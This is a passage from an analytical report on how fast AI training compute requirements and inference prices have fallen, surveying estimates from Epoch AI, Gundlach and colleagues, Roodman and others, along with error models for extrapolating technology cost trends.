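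If f is the same for every C, the gain is scale-independent, and a method that halves the compute of a small run also halves that of a huge one. If f changes with C, the gain is scale-dependent. Scaling laws show when this happens. Suppose the part of the loss above the floor is A·C^(−a) with the old method and B·C^(−b) with the new one. Setting the two losses equal gives:

f(C) = (A/B)^(1/b) · C^(1 − a/b)

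When a and b are equal, C cancels out and the gain is the same at every scale. When b is larger, the new method gets more out of each extra operation, so the gain grows as training runs get larger.

### From 44-fold in seven years to sixfold in one

AlexNet, a network from 2012, set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. Hernandez and Brown retrained it, trained later networks until they matched its accuracy on ImageNet, and counted the operations each required. By 2019, the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The compute needed had halved every 16 months, which is about a 1.7-fold reduction each year. Over the same seven years, Moore's law would have cut the cost of computing by a factor of 11.

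The gain reached 4.3-fold with a network from 2014, 21-fold with one from 2017 and 25-fold with one from 2018. But the total is sensitive to small choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images, and if its makers had stopped training then, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

The faster rate for image recognition, 2.5-fold a year, comes from Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who fitted an equation to classifiers' results. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the same approach to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. Their equation for the loss was:

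L = A / (N·e^(pt))^α + B / (D·e^(qt))^β

N is the number of parameters, D the amount of training text and t the time in years. The factors e^(pt) and e^(qt) treat algorithmic progress as if it increased N and D each year without requiring more compute. Training compute is roughly 6·N·D, so the compute needed for a fixed loss falls by a factor of e^(p+q) a year. In the best fit, it halves every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a 2.7-fold reduction a year.

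Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000-fold. Later papers often repeat this number, but no comparison in the data shows even a 10,000-fold gain. Ho and his co-authors also warned that some innovations may do little for small models.

The equation also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the estimate a lot in either direction, and that progress could be as much as nine times slower. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho calls this argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

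Because loss is only a rough guide to what a model can do, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale of capability. Each test is useful for only a year or two before models master it, but models that took several tests link the easy ones to the hard ones. The researchers then assumed that:

capability = k·ln F + b

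Capability depends on training compute and on the quality of the methods, b. The constant k measures how much capability rises with compute. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

Estimating k, the capability gained per unit of log compute, required models that differed in compute but not in algorithms. Only three model families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's LLaMA. The average k was 0.168, and b, the part of capability that comes from better algorithms, rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The compute requirement therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold a year. LLaMA 3.1 alone gives twentyfold, for unknown reasons, while the other two families give fivefold and fourfold. The full range of estimates runs from no progress to 50-fold a year. The estimate also assumes that gains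 do not depend on scale, which there was too little data to test.

Simpler ways of estimating the rate of algorithmic progress can be badly wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated to a year, that would mean the compute needed for the same performance falls more than 200-million-fold.

Ho's own best guess in 2026 was tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. His estimate includes post-training, which most of the others omit or capture poorly. But he found the figure hard to explain. At tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two networks have fairly similar designs.

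### Taking a modern model apart

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing gains by experiment. They took a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. A better way of normalising the signals inside the network cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.9. A better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, cut it by a factor of 1.7, and a newer way of encoding word order cut it by a factor of 1.4. Different schedules for the size of the weight adjustments made less than 5% difference.

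They also found that the modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design that reads text one token after another. Multiplying all the separate gains would give 21.7 times less. Four improvements made after 2017 together reduced compute by a factor of only 1.3, while multiplying their separate gains would give 3.6.

The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform even worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Testing a modern car by swapping in old parts one at a time would therefore overstate how much each modern part contributes. Forecasters who multiply the gains reported in separate papers probably overstate the combined gain in the same way.

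Adding published estimates for other improvements, including better data, brings the total to about 76-fold. This is far short of 22,000-fold, so the team next tested whether the gains grow with scale. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and fitted a scaling law to each. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. With these values, f(C) grows as C^0.28, so each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute almost doubles the Transformer's advantage. The advantage was 7.9-fold at the loss used for the first comparison and 29-fold at a lower loss. A Transformer with 2017-style components had an exponent of 0.089, so the improvements since then have hardly changed the exponent.

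A second scale-dependent gain came from correcting a rule for dividing extra compute between model size and data. OpenAI researchers published the rule, known as Kaplan scaling, in 2020, and it put too much into size. In 2022, a DeepMind team corrected it with Chinchilla scaling, under which model size and data grow at the same rate. The error had wasted little of the compute in small runs and more of it in large ones.

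Gundlach and colleagues then extended their results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain at that scale |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early Transformer | 352 |
| From Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 |
| Scale-independent improvements | 2.6 |
| All together | About 3,360 |

Because the gains multiply, we measure each change's share of the total by logarithms, which gives the first two changes 88%. The reconstructed total is equivalent to a 2.1-fold gain each year between 2012 and 2023. It is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate, and better data or many small innovations could explain the difference.

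The extrapolation is the weak point, because the largest experiments used no more than about 10¹⁸ operations and the table describes runs more than 10,000 times larger. If the gap between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to almost 36,000, even with curves that still passed through the measured results. The two big changes would still make up most of it. The team may also have underestimated the role of scale. They count mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites studies that put the gain at 7-fold or 20-fold in larger runs and found that it grows with compute.

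### Who gets the benefit

If the gains from better algorithms depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method researchers use for comparison. Suppose a developer trains mixture-of-experts Transformers with more compute each year but never changes the method. Its models appear to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. But they show no progress when compared with an ordinary Transformer, because they are always twice as efficient.

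Measured algorithmic progress can be fast even when better algorithms make old capabilities no cheaper to train. The physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes imagines a world in which everyone switched to Transformers in 2018 and nobody improved the method afterwards. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM were ten times larger at the scale of training in 2025 than at that of 2018, researchers using the LSTM as their baseline would measure algorithmic progress of about 39% a year. But the compute needed to reach any fixed level of performance would not have fallen since 2018, so someone who could not afford to train GPT-2 then would have to wait for cheaper chips.

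Small developers also gained less at their own scale. For training runs of 10¹⁶ operations, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, compared with a 32-fold gain from Moore's law. Using an earlier version of the same study, Forethought calculates that the compute requirement halved about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 for developers who kept scaling up. At a constant 10¹⁸ operations, it halved about every 13 months, and nearly all of that reduction came from the Transformer. These results suggest that developers with small budgets face longer delays than the *Meek Models* equations imply.

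Scale dependence would also weaken the MIRI draft's case for restricting research. If much algorithmic progress needs ever larger training runs, capping their size would slow some of that progress, and governments would have less need to restrict research. But if governments let training runs keep growing and tried only to hold back algorithms, they would probably fail. At today's scale, even a crude Transformer easily beats an LSTM, so somebody would notice that it works better.

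### DeepSeek-V3 and innovations that need compute

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) asked whether a developer with limited hardware could still make progress. They sorted innovations into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help little or even do harm until training runs are large. From published results, they estimated a 20- to 50-fold gain from the Transformer and a 7- to 11-fold gain from mixture of experts, and classed both as compute-dependent. Two compute-independent innovations, a normalisation method and the newer encoding of word order, each gave a gain of about 1.7-fold.

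They then trained language models of two sizes, about 50 million and 110 million parameters. A value below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

| Change | Gain in the smaller model | Gain in the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Three compute-independent innovations together | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Multi-query attention, which saves memory | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention, which considers only some of the earlier tokens | 0.52 | 0.96 |

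The two compute-dependent changes did less harm in the larger model, as the researchers expected, but they never beat the baseline. The gain that was supposed not to depend on compute fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. The experiment tested only two model sizes, both tiny, so it supports the general idea but is weak evidence of how any innovation performs at the frontier.

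DeepSeek-V3 is the main real-world case of better algorithms cutting training costs, because its developer had limited access to advanced chips. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, which are less powerful than H100s. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, it cost $5.576 million. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s and performed about as well or worse, which suggests an 11-fold gain in training efficiency.

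That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better algorithms, because the two developers also used different chips and data, and DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic at lower precision. DeepSeek's V3 still fits the usual relation between model size, data and compute. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard formulas to predict about 2.5 million chip-hours for a model like V3, close to the reported figure. V3 was cheap to train mainly because it is a mixture of experts, which uses only a small part of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

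Sanderson and colleagues conclude that even the strictest hardware controls could not stop progress completely. But DeepSeek-V3 is weak evidence about what small groups can do, because DeepSeek trained it on a cluster of 2,048 chips. The same run would take about 20 years on 16 of those chips, the number that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored.

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), Josephson, one of Sanderson's co-authors, estimates that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain. Josephson argues that developers need a lot of compute to discover that such an innovation works, as well as to benefit from it. Tom Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use hundreds of H100s, far more than most outsiders can get. This is compatible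 with Barnett's finding that many innovations took little compute to develop, because someone can invent a method on one machine even if finding out how valuable it is takes far more compute.

### GPT-2 for $73

Progress has made it much cheaper for small developers to match an old model. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week, which cost about $43,000 at the rental prices of the time. Nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it takes three hours on eight H100s and costs about $73, a drop of about 600-fold in seven years.

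Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests how the gain might break down:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Optimisation for a particular chip and training set-up | 2.5 |
| Better training data | 8 |
| All together | 600 |

The hardware factor comes from Epoch AI's estimate that computation per dollar grows about 30% a year. Byrnes chose the other factors to be plausible and to multiply to the right total, so they are not measurements. He says he has never trained a language model and did not check the details.

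The large factor for data is plausible because the two models learned from very different text. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Karpathy used FineWeb-Edu, a much more carefully selected collection of educational pages, which should help a lot on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

Byrnes separates optimisation from learning algorithms because optimisation has a ceiling. Engineers can rewrite software so that chips spend less time waiting for data, but the gains end once the chips are always busy. He thinks better learning algorithms, apart from the Transformer, have saved less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30% a year.

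That is far below the guess of Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who put progress at about fourfold a year in 2025. Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and slow connections between them cut the share of their capacity that does useful work from 60% to 40%. If engineers then bring it back to 60%, the company may record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, even though it has only returned to its earlier efficiency. Multiplying that gain by the company's growth in compute would overstate progress. Byrnes admits that Amodei knows far more about training than he does, and Amodei may also be counting gains from data or post-training.

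To compare the effects of data and design, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text from each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on different combinations of the two. With 10¹⁹ operations, moving from the oldest text to the newest gave a 12-fold gain on a set of fairly easy tests, while moving from the oldest recipe to the newest gave a 3.7-fold gain. Changing both gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, rather than the 44-fold predicted by multiplying the two separate gains.

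Better data may help small developers more than large ones, which would partly offset small developers' disadvantage with scale-dependent algorithms. A small model can learn only a limited amount, so its developers have to choose the training text carefully. A large model can learn from a huge, messy collection, and filtering may even make it worse by leaving too little text to train on. Public text collections are also free to anyone. However, frontier companies spend billions of dollars a year on data, including material they pay experts to write, and they have no reason to publish that data.

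### One steady trend or a few large steps

Progress in language model design seems to have come in a few large steps. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, was by far the largest and seems to explain most of the gains that researchers can trace to a particular change. The yearly figures look smooth partly because the training compute of notable models grew steadily, about fourfold a year, and each increase widened the Transformer's advantage over older designs. In a 2024 study, Ho and his co-authors compared the pace of progress before and after different years and found a pronounced difference only at 2017, though they had too little data to rule out smaller changes.

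Data has improved more gradually, and not every year. The Pile, a varied collection that includes legal opinions and computer code, did worse than its predecessor in Patel and Han's experiments, probably because their tests favor ordinary web prose. Most of the newer collections are selected from the same archive of web pages, which limits the gains from better curation.

The reasoning models that appeared in late 2024 were probably another large step. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the advantage of these models was equivalent to about ten times the pre-training compute. On the combined scale of 38 tests, frontier models improved almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, but the method for detecting such changes often gives false alarms. Experiments on pre-training don't capture the step to reasoning models, which may help explain why they show slower progress than insiders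 report. One of those insiders, Kaplan, said in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains in capability.

The estimates imply very different times for the cost of a $100 million training run to fall 10,000-fold, to $10,000, which an individual could afford. Each row assumes that computation per dollar keeps doubling every two years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the rate comes from | Years until the cost has fallen 10,000-fold |
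|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | Byrnes, learning algorithms since 2018 | 15.1 |
| 1.57-fold | Patel and Han, public methods and data in small runs | 11.5 |
| 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, growing training runs | 8.5 |
| 2.7-fold | Ho and colleagues (2024), loss on text | 6.9 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues (2025), scores on many tests | 4.3 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, including post-training | 3.5 |

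For an individual who trains a model alone with public methods and data, about ten years is a more realistic estimate than four for a 10,000-fold fall in cost. The 600-fold fall in the cost of training GPT-2 supports this estimate, since at that pace a 10,000-fold fall would also take about ten years. The faster rates apply better to companies that can run large experiments and learn from one another's models. Another large algorithmic advance could suddenly shorten the wait, and a small group might be unable to tell from its own experiments that one had occurred.

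## How fast the price of using a given capability has fallen

Once a developer has released a model's weights, the cost of running the model determines who can use its capabilities and how often. An attacker who can afford to check ten programs for security holes is much less dangerous than one who can afford to check a million. Running costs seem to have fallen faster than training costs, but researchers disagree widely about the rate.

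Nearly all the estimates use the prices companies charge, because few companies publish their costs. These prices probably understate the cost of running a private copy of a model, because a large host can serve hundreds of users each time it reads the model's weights from memory, and someone running a private copy cannot.

### Thirteenfold a year, and faster at first

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates the lowest cost of reaching a given score at different dates on five benchmarks, or standard tests, covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. The estimates allow for any model and any amount of reasoning. Since 2023, the cost of a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter, which compounds to about a 13-fold fall in a year.

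*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an extreme example from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% at an average cost of $0.30 a question. (The source gives this as o3's release date, but it is that of o3-mini, a smaller version.) Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for $0.0004 a question, about 1/725 as much.

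Prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year for the game puzzles and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. But on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, costs changed little for about a year and then dropped sharply in mid-2026, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026).

The price of a given score also falls more slowly the longer ago it was first achieved. It drops 66% a quarter at first (75-fold a year), but only 32% a quarter two years later (4.7-fold a year). Roodman and Bye suggest that AI companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology drive the price down.

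Suppose a task costs $10,000 when a model can first do it. The last column of this table applies if the decline in cost slows gradually over two years and then continues at 32% a quarter.

| Years after a model first manages the task | Price with a steady 13-fold yearly fall | Price with a fall that slows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $770 | $270 |
| 2 | $59 | $29 |
| 3 | $4.60 | $6.10 |
| 4 | $0.35 | $1.30 |

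Because the price falls faster at first, a high initial price gives governments less time to prepare than the average rate of decline implies. The later slowdown matters only after almost anyone can afford to use AI for the task.

### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Period | What the researchers priced | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's 2025 study | Late 2021 to early 2025 | A token from the cheapest model that reached a score | 9- to 900-fold |
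| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | A whole test, on the best-value models | 5- to 10-fold |
| Roodman | 2023 to 2026 | The cheapest way to reach a score | 13-fold |
| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | The typical list price of a token, at constant capability | 1.7-fold |

The annual price declines in Epoch AI's 2025 study range from ninefold to roughly 900-fold, partly because some were measured over short periods. The highest rate, for matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, is based on four models released within seven months. The fitted price fell about 50-fold in that time, which extrapolates to roughly 900-fold over a full year. The lowest rate, for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on a programming test, was measured over 18 months.

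The measured rate of decline also depends on the score chosen. The study's best-known result is that the price of matching GPT-4's performance on GPQA Diamond fell 40-fold a year. But GPT-4 scored only 33% on that test, where guessing at random gets about 25%. Small, cheap models soon matched that score, and the last one in the series, Microsoft's Phi 4, scored 53%.

The study also priced tokens rather than answers. A reasoning model may charge little per token but use thousands of them on one question. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price that any provider charged for them. They then fitted this equation:

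ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ · ln(s / (1 − s)) + β₂ · t

Here s is the model's score as a proportion and t is the date in years. The middle term adjusts for better models costing more, so β₂ measures how the price of a fixed score changes over time. To focus on good-value models, the analysis leaves out any that an earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

The researchers also tried to separate the causes of the fall. Anyone can offer to run an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. If prices fall faster when closed models are included, they attribute the difference to shrinking profit margins. They then divide the rate of decline for open-weight models by the improvement in hardware and attribute the rest to better algorithms, which here include better training data and distillation.

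| Source of the yearly fall | GPQA Diamond | High-school contest mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| More competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Better algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| All together | 5.3 | 11.7 |

Someone who runs downloaded weights never paid the seller's margin, so their rate excludes the first row. Their cost therefore falls about 4.6-fold a year on both tests. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, an earlier post by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, notes that competition stops lowering prices once they are close to cost, while technical progress can continue.

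These rates are uncertain. The 90% interval for GPQA Diamond runs from 2.4- to 11.5-fold. On a test of fixing real software bugs, the central estimate was 4.7-fold, but there were too few data to rule out a price increase. The hardware factor assumes that computation gets 30% cheaper each year, but it is based on an Epoch AI estimate that a dollar buys 30% more computation each year, which is a slightly smaller change. Using Epoch AI's figure would raise the factor for algorithms to about 3.5.

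Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. This fits Roodman's finding about age, since models usually reached the low scores earlier. A study that concentrates on recent achievements will therefore report a faster fall than one that follows old achievements for years.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a far smaller fall of about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, by measuring something closer to what official price statistics measure. He combined thousands of test scores into one scale of capability, then estimated how list prices per token changed for a fixed level on that scale. Companies rarely cut the prices of existing models. Nearly all the fall came when they introduced better models at similar prices, and half of it came in two months of 2025.

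Zhu's figure is low partly because it covers all models on sale, including expensive ones that a thrifty buyer would avoid. That can't be the whole explanation, because the price of the cheapest model above each of two fixed capability levels also fell by only 1.6-fold and 2.3-fold a year.

Changes in the number of tokens per answer probably explain much of the rest. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each of its tokens cost nearly three times as much, but the whole test cost only about a third as much.

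Who can afford a particular capability depends more on the cheapest way to get it than on the typical price of a token. The estimates by Roodman and by Gundlach and colleagues are therefore the most useful here. They suggest that the price falls roughly 5- to 13-fold a year, a range that includes Altman's figure of tenfold.

### What the prices leave out

AI companies may be selling below cost to win customers. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's summary, suggested that the price curve would be much flatter if it included the companies' losses. However, a subsidy that covered a constant share of costs would not change how fast prices fall, so that share would have to keep growing. If costs fell fivefold a year and prices fell 13-fold, companies that once charged their full costs would be charging about 6% of them after three years. Subsidies therefore seem unlikely to explain the whole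 difference, although companies that started with high profit margins could have cut prices a long way before making a loss.

List prices can also differ from what customers pay. Fortune (2026) reported, using data from the spending platform Ramp, that American businesses paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and 68 cents by September. Part of this fall probably came from customers choosing weaker models, which can shrink a company's AI bill even if no capability has become cheaper. The share of use going to frontier models dropped from 53% to 45% in about a month, and Zhu found no fall in quality-adjusted list prices between January and July 2026.

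Benchmark scores may make cheap models look better than they are. If a developer trains a small model on questions that resemble a test, or on the test itself, the model will score above its real ability. This problem especially affects studies based on the cheapest model that reaches a given score, because that method selects whichever cheap model does unusually well on the test.

Zhu checked for this problem in the tests that link older and newer models on his scale. Six of the nine he could check behaved differently for models released in different years, as expected if developers had trained on the questions. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it did change the distances between them, which determine the price trend. With one way of handling measurement error, the estimated yearly fall in price went from 59% to 32%.

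The most important omission for governance is probably the cost of long tasks. All these tests except the software one consist of short problems with answers that are easy to check. A person using an AI agent for real work may need several attempts, and somebody has to find out which attempt succeeded. If each attempt costs a dollars to run and c dollars to check, and succeeds with probability p, the average cost of a success is:

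(a + c) / p

Suppose an attempt costs $10 to run and $5 to check, and one in ten succeeds. Each success then costs $150. If the running cost falls 13-fold and nothing else changes, a success costs $58, only 2.6 times less. Even if the model were free to run, checking would cost $50 per success. Better models also succeed more often, which lowers both the running and checking costs per success, but the cost of checking each attempt may hardly fall.

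The cost of checking whether a model's output works differs greatly between kinds of misuse. A hacker can often test an attack automatically, so cheaper models directly lower the cost of hacking. Someone trying to make a pathogen has to test the model's advice in a laboratory, and lower token prices don't make that laboratory work cheaper.

Researchers have little direct evidence on the price of long tasks. Zhu tried to estimate the price per completed task but could not tell whether it had risen or fallen. He had only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, and his data covered just 14 of the 87 models on Roodman's list of the cheapest options.

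Some tasks don't have a single price. METR (2026), a group that tests AI agents, notes that an agent's score can keep rising at high levels of spending. On such a task, a tester who sets a low budget may conclude that a model lacks a skill that a user who spends more could get from it.

### Distillation makes models smaller

The cost of an answer is roughly the product of three quantities:

cost of an answer = T × N × k

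The cost of writing a response is T × N × k, where T is the number of tokens the model writes, N is the number of parameters it uses for each token, and k is the cost per parameter of producing a token. Using more parameters requires more arithmetic and more reading from memory. Cheaper chips and better software for running models lower k. Developers can lower T by training models to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.

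Distillation mainly lowers N, because a small model trained to imitate a large one's written-out reasoning can reach a score that once required a much larger model. Mixture-of-experts designs and longer training on more data also lower N. Nobody has measured how much of the fall in price comes from distillation alone.

Cheap models therefore depend partly on expensive ones. If developers stopped training better large models, they could keep distilling the existing ones for a while, but small models would have no stronger teacher to learn from. A cap on large training runs would also slow the arrival of cheap models with new capabilities. It would do less to stop existing capabilities from getting cheaper, because the models that can teach them already exist.

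Blocking outsiders from a closed model's outputs might slow rivals who use distillation to catch up, but the owner could still distil the model and sell the smaller version cheaply.

Distillation probably also has limits. Epoch AI expects that models below some number of parameters are too small to be good general agents, however good the distillation. Heavily distilled models seem more brittle, and they do disproportionately well on benchmarks. The price of dependable performance on unfamiliar tasks may therefore have fallen more slowly than the price of a given benchmark score.

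### How long a new capability stays expensive

New capabilities can be very expensive to use at first. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran a version of o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Toby Ord argues that such costs will persist because reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning, which users have to pay for every time they use the model.

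Ord based part of his argument on a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Using 100 times as much computation to answer questions from a mathematics contest raised the model's score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in computation for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as much. Matching the larger gain would take two 100-fold increases in reinforcement learning, or 10,000 times as much computation.

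Epoch AI agrees that harder tasks often need more steps, but it doubts that the costs will last. Ord compared models that were each the best available when they came out, so he did not track how the price of each capability changed afterwards. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that this price falls 5- to 10-fold a year. In its example, an AI can copy a complex piece of economic software for $50,000. At a 10-fold yearly fall, the same job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Epoch AI also thinks the chart is weak evidence, because OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axis and developers have probably made reinforcement learning more efficient since then.

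Ord's worry and Epoch AI's answer can both be right, because one is about the newest capabilities and the other about each capability as it ages. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of getting a record score rose 3- to 18-fold a year on their three tests, though only a handful of models set records. If each year's new capabilities start at a higher price, they take longer to become cheap. When the starting price rises r-fold a year and each capability then gets g times cheaper a year, the wait for a given price grows every year by:

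ln r / ln g years

If starting prices triple each year and the price of a given capability falls tenfold each year, next year's capabilities would take about half a year longer than this year's to fall to the same price. If starting prices rise 18-fold and the yearly fall is fivefold, they would take 1.8 years longer. Starting prices cannot rise that fast for long, because few customers would pay them.

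High running costs therefore delay wide use, but not for very long. A thousandfold fall in price, from $50,000 to $50, would take 2.7 years at Roodman and Bye's slowing rates, three years at a steady tenfold a year, and 4.3 years at fivefold a year. The delay also applies only to people with little money. A government or a rich criminal group could pay $50,000 on the first day, and anyone who needs the capability only once may find a high price worth paying.

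Governments could use the high initial price as a warning. Ben Cottier of Epoch AI, in the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, says new capabilities are harder to prepare for when models do better the more people spend on them and the same performance soon becomes cheap. A tester who spends $10 on each task will miss a dangerous skill that costs $1,000 to reveal, but if the price falls tenfold each year, anyone could have that skill for $10 two years later. Testers who spend $1,000 now would give defenders those two years to prepare.

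## How far ahead the trends can be projected

Those two years of warning, like all the earlier waiting times, depend on prices continuing to fall at about their past rate. Researchers have tested how well such projections work for dozens of other technologies. Their results show how wrong a careful forecast usually is and how much worse it gets when the record is short, though they can't be used to predict what AI will cost in 2031.

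### Moore's law and Wright's law

Forecasters often assume that a technology's cost falls by the same percentage every year, which extends Moore's law from transistors to everything else. If c₀ is the cost today and r the rate of decline, the cost after t years is:

cost = c₀ · e^(−r·t)

Wright's law ties cost to experience instead. If x is the number of units that manufacturers have ever made, and B is the cost of the first one, then:

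cost = B · x^(−w)

Each doubling of cumulative production, x, cuts the cost by the same percentage, which depends on the exponent w. Theodore Wright proposed the idea in 1936 after studying the cost of aeroplanes. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) notes that he considered only how manufacturers learn to build a fixed design more cheaply, and left out improvements from new designs.

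In 2013, Bela Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues compared Wright's law and Moore's law with several alternatives. Wright's law gave the best forecasts and Moore's law came close behind, according to a passage quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019). Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, call the result roughly a tie. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found that in the vast majority of cases the two laws' forecast errors had the same sign and a similar size.

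Moore's law, which ties falling cost to time, and Wright's law, which ties it to cumulative production, are hard to tell apart because production often grows exponentially too. Suppose the total number of chips ever made doubles each year while their cost falls 1.3-fold. Both laws then fit the data perfectly, and their predictions differ only if production growth changes. If governments held growth in the total to 20% a year, Moore's law would still predict a 1.3-fold yearly fall in cost, but Wright's law would predict only about 1.07-fold. A limit on chip production might therefore slow the trend a lot or hardly at all, and past prices are a poor guide to which. Lower prices can also increase production, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Wright's law is even harder to apply to algorithms, because nobody manufactures them in units.

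### How errors grow with time

Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + n

The drift μ is the average yearly change, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper, and n is a random shock with standard deviation s. Shocks in this model are permanent, so if a memory shortage makes chips 20% more expensive this year, the best forecast for every later year also rises by 20%. In the older approach, which fits a straight line to the logarithm of the cost, prices should return to the line after a shock.

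To forecast the cost h years ahead, one measures the average change over the last m yearly changes and extends it. The variance of the error is:

s² · (h + h²/m)

The h term in the brackets comes from new shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The h²/m term comes from error in estimating the drift, and it grows much faster as the horizon lengthens. At a five-year horizon, the expression in brackets is 13.3 if the drift is estimated from three yearly changes and 5.5 if it is estimated from fifty. The typical forecast error is proportional to the square root of this expression, so it is about 1.6 times as large with the shorter record.

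A short record also adds uncertainty because the forecaster has to estimate s from the same few numbers. Farmer and Lafond correct for this by multiplying the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated s², by (m − 1)/(m − 3). The correction is negligible with fifty changes, but it doubles the result with five. With three, the formula divides by zero, so three yearly changes can't support a trustworthy error bar. Epoch AI's newest hardware series covers only three years, so its 49% yearly gain is a weak basis for projecting five years ahead.

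More frequent measurements don't solve this. A trend's estimated average speed (its drift) is the last log cost minus the first, divided by the number of years between them, so the points in between cancel out. Quarterly data improve the estimate of how noisy the trend is, but estimating its drift more precisely takes a longer record.

Shocks also tend to come in runs, with one unusually good year followed by another. Farmer and Lafond allow for this with a parameter θ, which changes the variance to:

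s² · [(1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²) · (h + h²/m) − 2θ] / (1 + θ²)

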